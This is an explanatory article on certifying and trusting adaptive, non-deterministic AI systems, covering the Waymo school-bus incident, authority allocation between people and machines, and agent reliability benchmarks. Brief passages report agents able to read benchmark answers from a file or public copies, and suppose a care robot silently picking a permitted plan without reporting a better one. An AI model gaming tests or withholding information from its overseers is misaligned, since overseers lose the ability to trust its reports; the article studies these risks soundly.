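# Trusting adaptive and non-deterministic AI systems to make decisions when control passes between people and machines

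## What makes adaptive and non-deterministic systems hard to trust

Many automated systems share decisions with people. An autopilot flies until the pilot takes the controls, and a customer-service program handles a complaint until it passes the case to an employee. Some of these systems also change with experience, or can respond differently to the same situation. Regulators and engineers have decades of practice in approving machines whose behavior is fixed and repeatable, but far less in establishing that a changeable machine can be trusted to hold control, give it up to a person and take it back.

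An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how an error can enter when a machine passes a decision to a person and then acts on the answer. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, met a school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped, as state law requires. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had not yet determined the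 cause. The agent never drove the car; in the industry standard that the board cites, remote assistance means providing information or advice.

Waymo had already changed its software because of school buses. In December 2025 it notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, of a recall to update 3,067 vehicles. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether that update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

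Anyone asked to approve such an arrangement has to decide what evidence to rely on, because tests of the old software may not hold for the new software, and tests of the car alone leave out the agent in Michigan. A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, met the same difficulty in aviation. Its report, *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), singled out one challenge that cut across all the others: how to assure that advanced systems, especially those running adaptive or non-deterministic software, would make flying safer.

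### Adaptive, non-deterministic, both or neither

The committee called a system adaptive if it changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings and learns from real or simulated experience, so that its response to the same inputs varies over time. It called a system non-deterministic if it will not always respond to identical inputs in exactly the same way. A non-deterministic system may or may not learn.

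A fan controller whose only input is the room temperature can be adaptive, non-deterministic, both or neither. If it turns the fan on at 30 degrees and above, it is neither, because a reading of 29.7 always leaves the fan off. Suppose the controller instead lowers its threshold by half a degree after any day on which the room overheats. If the room overheats on Monday, a reading of 29.7 leaves the fan off that day, but the same reading on Tuesday turns it on. This controller is adaptive but deterministic, so two copies with the same history will always agree. If the threshold is fixed but the controller draws a random number whenever the reading lies between 29 and 31, perhaps so that a hundred fans in one building do not all start at once, it is non-deterministic but not adaptive. A controller with both the moving threshold and the random draw is adaptive and non-deterministic.

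The moving threshold also shows that "identical inputs" is ambiguous. The learning controller will seem inconsistent to a tester who sees only the thermometer, but perfectly regular if the tester also knows its history. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI system is "random" arises because people differ on how much of its situation they count as input.

### Where the variation comes from

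The behavior of these systems can vary because of deliberate random sampling, the computing hardware, changes in the environment and learning. Addressing one source of variation usually doesn't address the others, so each needs to be considered separately.

Sampling is easiest to see in a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

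*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *T*, the temperature, controls how far the probabilities spread out. In their example, four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.637 and the runner-up 0.202. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2. The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 selects the top token and a draw of 0.7 selects the runner-up.

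In a chat, choosing the runner-up token may only change the phrasing. The consequences are greater in an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan, operate other software and act on the results. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute, where a difference of one token determines whether the agent looks up the order or escalates the case to a human. The random draw therefore determines whether control passes to a person.

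Sampling of this kind is repeatable in principle, because the random numbers come from a formula that always generates the same sequence from the same starting value, the seed. Engineers can reuse the seed, or they can set the temperature to zero, which in practice means always taking the top-scoring token. Neither step guarantees identical behaviour, because the scores can shift with the hardware.

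Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, in which the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078125. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1, because each is too small to change the rounded total. A difference of that size can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

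Yuan and colleagues turned sampling off and ran four small models on twelve hardware set-ups, varying the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition set has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points; on a set of 500 problems, the spread was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the spread on the competition problems disappeared.

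A user of a commercial service sees the same effect even when the chips stay the same. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is and alters the calculation. Because of rounding, the result depends on the order of operations, which changes with other people's traffic. Engineers can remove this source of variation if they accept somewhat slower processing, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact repeatability as a solvable engineering problem.

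Even a deterministic model would not make a deployed system repeat itself, because the system's inputs change. An aircraft's airspeed readings contain sensor noise, and an agent may consult a database or web page that has changed since the last run. Hydari and Iqbal point out that to repeat a run exactly, a tester must freeze or replay the retrieved documents, the available tools, the clock, and people's replies.

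Unlike the other sources, learning can make test results out of date because it changes the odds of what a system will do. If those odds are fixed, enough repeated runs will reveal them, and the estimate will stay good as long as the system and its conditions stay the same. A developer can keep learning from changing the odds by freezing a model after training, so that the numbers inside it no longer change, before putting it into service. A model that learns in service keeps adjusting those numbers from live experience, so last month's test describes an earlier version of the model.

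Many systems fall between these cases. An agent built on a frozen model may keep a memory of earlier conversations, which makes the system around the model adaptive. A company may also replace one frozen version with another, as Waymo did with its recall, so the service the public uses changes even though each version is fixed. Regulators treat these ways of changing differently.

### Why conventional certification does not fit

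Conventional approval has three parts. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, validation checks that it serves its intended purpose, and certification is an authority's formal approval based on both. In civil aviation, the software guidance described by the National Research Council calls for extensive examination and testing of every logic path. This method depends on repeatability, because an examiner can generalise from a test to a flight only if the same input produces the same output, within some measurement error.

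That inference does not hold between runs of a non-deterministic system, or over months as a system adapts. There are also too many possible paths to examine them all. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a passage of only 20 tokens has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible versions.

Freezing the model and removing the randomness would restore repeatability, but the model would still lack the written specification that a conventional component has. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples. An examiner can check a braking controller against a written stopping distance, but no comparable sentence defines "pedestrian" for a vision system that learned from photographs. The system may have learned some accidental feature of the photographs instead.

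The same committee compared a leading image classifier's 97.0% accuracy on a standard benchmark with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher, though the comparison is loose because the benchmark counts mistakes per photograph and many mistakes are harmless. Redundancy can close some of the gap. Six classifiers that each erred 3% of the time would all be wrong at once in fewer than one in a billion cases if their errors were independent. Classifiers trained on similar photographs are unlikely to err independently, which is one reason to add a different kind of sensor, such as radar.

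Repeatability is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a deterministic system can repeat a dangerous mistake every time, while a non-deterministic one may vary only among acceptable actions. The 2014 committee proposed judging systems by whether they consistently produce an acceptable outcome across a representative set of conditions, even if individual test results vary. It also doubted that statistical evaluation alone would be enough for autonomous systems. Eleven years later, the National Academies committee still found that machine learning in safety-critical systems needed new standards, regulations and testing methods.

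### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Even if an examiner found an adequate method, people might still refuse to use the system, or use it carelessly. The National Research Council committee insisted that trust exists in people's minds, rather than being a trait of the system, and grows out of their perception and experience.

*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) adopts a definition of trust that applies to both people and machines. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which the paper defines as the demonstrable likelihood that the system performs as designed "under any set of conditions". But no finite body of evidence covers every condition, and a badly designed system can perform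 exactly as designed. A usable definition is the demonstrated likelihood that a system behaves acceptably under stated conditions. Reliance is a person's behavior, such as accepting an output, leaving the machine in control, or looking away.

In practice, an operator's trust in a system does not always match how trustworthy the system is. An operator who wrongly doubts a sound system falls back on slower methods, and one who trusts a weak system too much stops supervising it. Operators can also keep relying on a system they no longer trust, so reliance alone does not show trust. The 2014 committee noted that pilots who have lost their manual skills may be reluctant to take over even when the automation is clearly faulty.

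This is the background to the committee's best-known claim, that verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient" to engender trust in adaptive and non-deterministic systems. The claim that they are not sufficient is persuasive. A certificate can contribute to trust, as any expert recommendation can, but people also draw on their own experience of a system and their understanding of how it works and what it is for. A certificate also describes a system only as it was on a particular date. The committee therefore wanted continued monitoring, an investigation after every incident, and limits on what the system could do, with its authority growing as confidence grew.

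"Necessary" makes better sense as a claim about justified trust than about psychology, since people readily trust things that nobody has certified. Without some systematic evidence of trustworthiness, confidence in a system is a guess. On that reading, the aim is trust that matches the evidence, which will sometimes mean less trust.

### Judging the person and the machine together

The committee argued that twentieth-century aviation could assess the aircraft and the crew separately because the crew supplied nearly all the intelligence in the system and the two sets of standards were largely independent. Once aircraft and crew share judgement, assessing each separately is no longer enough to assess the whole system. The National Research Council report therefore distinguishes trust in the software from trust in the complete system of hardware, software and human operator. The National Academies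 describe a line of research that also treats person and machine as a team, and examines whether their combined behaviour meets the target for risk.

The error rate of a person and a machine working together depends heavily on how their judgments are combined, as some invented figures for the school-bus case show. Suppose the car's software misreads one active bus in 1,000, a remote agent misreads one in 100, the car refers every bus to the agent, and their mistakes are independent. If the car moves only when both judge the signals inactive, it will wrongly pass one active bus in 100,000. If the agent's answer is final, the car will wrongly pass one in 100, ten times as many as with the software alone. The stricter rule causes more delays, since a false alarm from either party keeps the car waiting. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because if the agent looks through the car's own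 cameras, whatever hides the signals from the software may hide them from the agent too. Testing the software and the agent separately would give the same two error rates under either rule, so it would not reveal the difference between the rules.

The public already judges an automated system together with the people who can step in. In a 2011 survey cited by the 2014 committee, 8% of the public supported passenger aircraft that fly themselves with no pilot on board, and 77% supported them if a pilot on board could intervene in an emergency. Whether that trust was justified depends on what the pilot could actually do in an emergency.

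Adaptation makes the pilot's task harder. With a deterministic machine, people build a mental model that lets them predict what it will do next, and they accept responsibility for their instructions on that basis. If the machine has learned since they last held control, their mental model may be out of date just when they need it. Taking over control is dangerous even with conventional equipment. The 2014 committee described autopilots that disengage when they detect certain failures, leaving a pilot who may have had no warning to fly a degraded aircraft. The committee judged that this demands more than is reasonable of the pilot's workload, skill and decision-making. The handover can be the most dangerous part of the flight even if the autopilot met its specification and the pilot holds a valid licence.

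## Deciding what the machine may decide and who is in charge

Aircraft designers decide which decisions the autopilot will make and when it will hand them to the pilot, years before a pilot has to take over a degraded aircraft. In doing so, they divide authority, which is the right to make a decision or carry out an action at a given moment. Testers need this division in writing because they can't tell whether a machine has exceeded its authority until someone has defined the limits.

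### Breaking a job into parts

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that automation can take over four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing between options and carrying out the choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a description of a system needs to give the degree of automation for all four. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds on this model in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024).

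In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie describes a home-care robot that looks after an elderly person and is leased out and maintained by a health-care provider. Suppose that one of its jobs is to deal with falls. It collects information from motion sensors and a microphone, judges whether the person has fallen or only lain down, decides whether to call an ambulance, and places the call. A designer could automate everything except the decision. The robot would then do nearly all the work but have almost no authority, because it would have to ask whether to call and wait for a reply.

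Under the 2000 model, a designer chooses the settings by proposing a degree of automation for each function and asking how it would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation and skills. The designer then asks how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a mistake would be, and revises the proposal. No relative could listen for a fall day and night, so the robot should acquire the information. An unnecessary ambulance is expensive and frightening, which is a reason to leave the decision with the person, but someone who has lost consciousness cannot decide anything. The robot therefore needs authority to call one by itself when nobody answers.

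A person can have less authority than it seems if the machine does the analysis. When the robot wrongly concludes that the person is resting, it never asks its question, so the person can't use their right to answer. A call button that bypasses the robot's analysis would restore some of that authority.

EASA applies the same approach to individual tasks. In one example, a pilot and an AI system share the work of a descent. The system manages speed, including the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. A task may move between them, but they may never hold it at the same time. EASA also distinguishes the fixed set of tasks a system can be given from those it holds at a given moment. A system in charge of altitude might manage only speed during the cruise, and speed and flaps during the climb, but it may never take on a task outside its fixed set.

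### What a level describes

Regulators and manufacturers often reduce these choices to a single number. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four broad levels, from 0 to 3. Its 2024 guidance subdivides levels 1 to 3. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5.

At SAE Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must still watch the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under stated conditions, and a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over under its stated conditions, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car can drive itself without being limited to stated conditions.

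| EASA level | What the machine does | Authority the person keeps | Nearest SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Unaffected | None |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | 0 |
| 1B | Helps a person choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency | Full | 0 |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction; the person can check every decision | Full | 1 and 2 |
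| 2B | Makes some decisions by itself and readjusts the sharing of tasks with the person during the operation | Partial | None |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the person can step in after an alert | Limited | 3 |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | 4 and 5 |

The last column is approximate, since the two scales serve different purposes. An SAE level describes the feature in use, so a car can change level during a journey. An EASA level stays fixed at the highest level the system can reach, because it helps determine how much evidence the applicant must produce. EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level.

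The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is important on both scales. In a car, the machine takes over watching the road at Level 3. In EASA's scheme, a person can intervene in every decision or action at Level 2 but can override the machine at Level 3A only when safety requires it. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the guidance that covers Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. According to a blogger's summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would allow "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a human.

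An autonomy level leaves out much of what an approver needs to know. A shuttle that circles one car park in daylight and a taxi that crosses a whole city in the rain can both be at SAE Level 4. Waymo's taxis are also at Level 4, which doesn't indicate that they sometimes rely on a remote agent's answer. A higher level also doesn't mean better performance. Gillespie reports that the English and Scottish Law Commissions consider autonomy levels legally meaningless.

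Researchers have made similar complaints about an older ten-level scale, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human time to stop the action, and at level ten it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) collects criticisms that the scale lacks empirical validation and ignores moral responsibility and changes of level during an operation. Sheridan later described the scale as a rudimentary idea that he had never meant as a guideline.

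Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale's single dimension implies that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. An ordinary autopilot shows that this is possible. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude and leaves the autopilot to make continuous small adjustments, but can change either setting or disconnect the autopilot at any moment.

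Automation and human control are less independent when events move fast. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. A stop button would not help much, because the damage would be done before anyone could press it. People can still control such a system, but only beforehand, for example by capping the size of its trades. Shneiderman is right that automation need not reduce human control, provided that the designer can say when a person exercises it.

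### The actions each part may take alone

Gillespie offers a way to set such limits inside a system. A part's "authorised power" is the range of actions it may take without referring to its superior, and everything outside that range is forbidden. The part may be a person, a machine or a mixture of both.

These parts form a hierarchy, adapted from an architecture for military command, in which each part answers to exactly one superior. A human leader is at the top. Below the leader come the interface, a manager that allocates tasks, managers for the individual tasks, and the people and equipment that do the work. Two parts can exchange a task only if the level above them authorises it. An investigator can then trace any action up a single line to whoever allowed it.

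A part that receives a task first checks that the task is within its power. It then draws up possible plans, predicts their consequences and ranks them. Before acting, it checks whether it may carry out its chosen plan, and if not, it tries another. If none of the plans is within its power, it switches to a fail-safe mode and informs its superior.

This arrangement suits systems that learn or vary, because it separates proposing an action from authorising one. A learning algorithm may suggest something different each day while the limits on what that part of the system can do stay the same. However, the limits only block actions that somebody thought to exclude, so a robot authorised to offer drinks can still offer one to a person who is choking.

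The order of the steps also has a weakness. Suppose the care robot detects that the person has become confused, and its top-ranked plan is to ask a doctor to review the medicines. If it lacks the authority to do that, it may choose a permitted plan, such as repeating a reminder, without telling its superior about the better one. Gillespie recommends triggers that refer defined types of critical action to the human leader before they happen, since the leader cannot query every decision. Designers could add a trigger that makes the robot report whenever it rejects a much better option for lack of authority.

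The rule of one superior can also be hard to apply. Gillespie concedes that a small team, whose leader also does some of the lower-level work, does not fit the hierarchy neatly. The care robot poses a different problem because the elderly person is its leader but a doctor writes the prescriptions. One solution is to treat the prescription as a limit instead of an order, so that the doctor sets bounds in advance and the robot follows the person's instructions within those bounds.

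### Writing an operational domain

Limits on what a system may do make sense only under particular conditions. A robot that can safely carry soup across a dry floor might not be able to do so on a wet one. The operational domain is the list of conditions under which a system is approved to act.

EASA asks applicants to first describe how people will use the system: who the users are, what they want to achieve, who performs which task, and what happens in a set of scenarios. Some scenarios must cover the AI performing badly. The applicant then identifies the conditions that matter, such as place and weather, and gives each a permitted range.

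Some ranges depend on one another. A robot that takes spoken instructions might cope with 70 decibels of background noise when the speaker is within a metre, but only 55 from across the room. A single noise limit of 70 would let the robot act on instructions it could not hear properly, and a limit of 55 would rule out conversations that work well.

The rest of the robot's domain might specify one resident, a single floor without steps, medicines that a pharmacist has loaded, and a working telephone connection. The robot or a person must be able to tell when each condition stops being true, so a phrase such as "normal household conditions" would be useless because no one could test it. If only one resident may receive medicine, for instance, the robot must be able to tell that resident from a visiting sister.

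For a component that learns from data, EASA also wants a more detailed version, which it calls the operational design domain. (The car industry uses that term for the conditions under which a whole driving system may operate.) Developers use EASA's version to select and check their data, so if the robot must recognise a fall in a dim bedroom, its training and test data must include dim bedrooms.

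Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify all the relevant conditions in a complex environment, because it contains too many unknowns. That is a good reason to keep the first domain small. They acknowledge that unforeseen events become less likely when designers simplify the environment or the system.

### An authority table

A designer can combine these pieces in a table with one row for each decision. The one below is for the care robot. The times and limits are invented, but the rule against forcing medicine on the person comes from Gillespie, who points out that doing so would legally be assault.

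| Decision | Who holds it | Limits | Who may take it back | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the person that a dose is due | Robot | At most three reminders; the robot may learn the best moment, within 30 minutes of the set time | The person, by silencing reminders for the day | The robot stops after the third reminder and tells the nurse |
| Unlock a dose | Robot | Only the prescribed amount, once, within two hours of the set time | The person, by declining it | The compartment stays locked |
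| Take the medicine | The person | The robot may not use force or deception | Nobody | The robot records a missed dose and tells the nurse |
| Change a prescription | Doctor | The robot may report symptoms but may not alter a dose | The doctor | The robot continues or withholds the medicine, as the doctor specified in advance |
| Call an ambulance after a suspected fall | The person; the robot after 30 seconds without a reply | The robot may call and unlock the front door, but may not lift the person | The person, by cancelling the call | The robot calls |
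| Widen any limit in this table | Provider | Only after tests, and with the person's consent | The provider or the person | The limits stay as they are |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. For example, no single fallback is safe for all medicines, since missing a sleeping pill is usually harmless but missing a heart drug may not be. The doctor therefore has to decide for each medicine whether to continue or withhold it.

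The table also limits how far the robot may adapt. The robot can learn that the person prefers a reminder after breakfast, but it cannot expand its own powers because it has performed well. Reviewers can check the table for blank cells and for decisions assigned to two parties at once. A row for Waymo's school-bus question would have had to state whether the remote agent's "No" was enough to let the car move.

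### Tool or teammate

A table like this assigns each decision to a person or a machine before the work begins. Some researchers think capable AI systems need a more flexible arrangement, in which the person and the machine redistribute tasks as they work.

Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision is a poor way to control AI systems built on large general-purpose models. A supervisor who mostly watches loses track of the situation, gets out of practice and trusts the system too much. They cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. An investigation found that its operators often lost awareness of the aircraft tracks, that training standards were missing and that the procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. The supervisor also struggles to recognise anomalies in a non-deterministic model, because its normal behaviour varies.

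Their alternative is teaming, in which the human contributes throughout instead of stepping in only when something fails. Team members need a shared understanding of their tasks and of each other's limits, and they must report changes in their own state. They must also be able to commit to an action so that others can plan around it, and develop conventions by working together repeatedly.

EASA's Level 2B follows a similar idea. Its example, for an aircraft with a reduced crew, is a "virtual co-pilot" that shares goals with the pilot, talks in ordinary language and renegotiates who does what. EASA says that AI systems do not really have situation awareness, and that it uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

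The US Federal Aviation Administration rejects this vocabulary. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, and rules out calling it a co-pilot even if it performs autopilot functions. The agency argues that talk of a machine colleague blurs responsibility, which belongs to the people who design and maintain the system unless the law assigns it elsewhere. It adds that such talk encourages pilots to expect human-like failures, when the machine malfunctions in notably different ways. University of Maryland HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on Shneiderman's work, likewise favours "supertools" and remotely operated devices as models for design.

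Supporters of teaming can reply that calling a machine a tool does not keep its operator alert. The FAA wants pilots to understand the automation's modes and malfunctions, and practising with the automation is a plausible way to learn them. A rigid division of tasks can also fail when circumstances change, even if its designers assigned responsibility clearly.

The strongest counterargument is that engineers can meet most of the four requirements without making the system a teammate. They can require it to display its status, announce an action before taking it, and do what it announced. The evidence for going further is also thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, in which O'Neill and others found a severe lack of testing in real-world settings. Most of the experiments used laboratory simulations, and the teams usually worked together only briefly.

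Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that the debate continues and proposes treating AI as both tool and collaborator, with humans keeping the leading role and ultimate authority. The FAA's advice on wording is safer, because pilots lose nothing by being told that they are dealing with a machine. The teaming literature is more useful for design because it offers more guidance on what the machine should communicate.

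The two sides still differ over whether the machine may reassign tasks during an operation. Designers can treat reassignment like any other decision and give it a row in the authority table. If the care robot may take over the pill box when its owner seems confused, designers have to specify in that row what counts as confusion, how the owner gets the box back, and whom the robot tells.

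## Testing a system that does not always behave the same way

Testers can take their first list of failures from an authority table, because any action outside its limits counts as a failure. If the care robot unlocks a dose three hours late, it has failed, even if the delay does no harm. The same system may pass a test today and fail it tomorrow, so testers also need to measure how often such failures happen. Before testing, they have to decide what counts as a failure, which conditions to test and how many times to repeat each test.

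### Defining failure

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure covers the process as well as the result. An airline's AI agent that changes the right booking for the right customer but skips the identity check has failed, because the next caller might be an impostor. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the question to a person. Testers should also count unnecessary referrals, because otherwise a system that referred everything would never fail.

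The type of error can matter as much as the number of errors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. A cruder log would record four errors without their type, although four missed dangers would be much worse than four needless interventions. The paper finds that leaving out such detail can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the crude data cautiously.

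Deciding whether the monitor was right can be difficult. If it allows a manoeuvre, the next few seconds show whether the manoeuvre was safe, but if it brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, so their count of errors depends partly on the quality of the simulator. Every human takeover creates the same difficulty, because testers cannot observe what the car would have done if the driver had not taken the wheel.

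### Choosing representative conditions

A failure rate describes a system only under the conditions in which it was measured. Salako and Muhammad therefore divide a car's record into slices, each covering one set of conditions, such as driving by day on dry urban streets, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. To estimate how often the system will fail in service, testers need to sample these conditions in the proportions in which they occur. To find faults, they should concentrate on hard cases, but the failure rate in those cases will not be the rate that users experience.

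Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions, because just thirty conditions, each either present or absent, produce more than a billion combinations. The National Research Council committee concluded that faster computers would not keep up with the growth in combinations, and called for methods that go beyond feeding in inputs and checking outputs.

Software agents are harder to test because nobody can list all the web pages, tools and requests they will encounter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the classical definition of reliability, the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, does not yet fit agents. They offer working measurements instead, including some that take a task the agent can do and change something that should make no difference. They reworded each request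 five ways, changed the format of dates and field names, and simulated faults such as time-outs in a fifth of the agent's tool calls.

Most of the agents handled broken tools well, but some had trouble with reworded requests. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the worst agent kept only 76% of its normal accuracy when requests were reworded, and the best kept 96%. A test set with one fixed wording per task would not have revealed this problem.

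The test can also be faulty. The team used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one benchmark, so the team kept only the other 26. In the second, the team discovered that agents could find the correct answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites that hosted copies. It blocked these routes and published corrected results.

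### Repeating each test

Running a task once gives a pass or a fail, which says little about a system whose odds of success lie somewhere in between. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate what they call outcome consistency:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task *t*. For a task with a success rate of 0.9, the score is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. At a success rate of 0.5, the score is 0 because an even chance is the least predictable case. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, just like one that always succeeds. The score measures predictability but does not measure competence, so an accuracy figure should accompany it.

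Two other measures express the same odds more practically. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate on a task | Consistency | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 43% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
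| 0.1 | 0.64 | almost 0% | 57% |
| 0.0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters to a programmer who asks for eight drafts and keeps the best one, but an airline whose agent issues refunds unattended needs every refund to be right, so it should look at the second-to-last column. An agent that gets a refund right nine times in ten will get eight in a row right less than half the time.

Average accuracy alone does not determine the all-of-*k* figure. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Both average 90%, but on a randomly chosen task, the first has a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts and the second has a 58% chance. The second agent is also easier to manage, because its operator can learn which tasks not to assign it.

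### What the agent study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other, τ-bench, supplied the 26 airline tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times.

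The team calculated twelve metrics in four groups. Four measure how consistent an agent is in its outcomes, the types of action it takes, the order of those actions, and the resources it uses. Three measure robustness to the changes described above. Three measure how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, which helps determine when it should pass a task to a person. The last two measure safety, based on how often the agent broke a rule and how serious the violations were. The team left the safety metrics out of its overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

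Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency, not far below the most accurate agent's 0.85. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

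The study's latest additions were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the findings may not hold for models released since.

Differences in consistency scores between agents partly reflect their accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time overall can score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 16.7% accuracy cannot score below 0.44, because it must fail most of its runs. Five runs is also a small sample, and small samples tend to look more lopsided than the odds behind them. An agent with exactly even odds on every task would therefore score about 0.2 on average instead of 0. The preprint's figures are out of date because the original formula wrongly gave a score of zero to every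 task with mixed results.

The finding that a system can have high accuracy but low repeatability, or the reverse, does not depend on these details. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much authority it has. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

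### Why answers vary with random sampling turned off

The team set the temperature to zero where it could, to keep random sampling from causing variation. Reasoning models have no such setting and ran with their providers' defaults. The agents still gave different results from run to run, partly because of the rounding effects that Yuan and colleagues measured across different hardware.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a language model server can respond differently to the same request mainly because it handles the request in batches of varying size. The server is deterministic if its input is the whole batch, but each user sees only their own request. A popular explanation, that a graphics chip's many cores add their numbers in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave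 exactly the same result each time.

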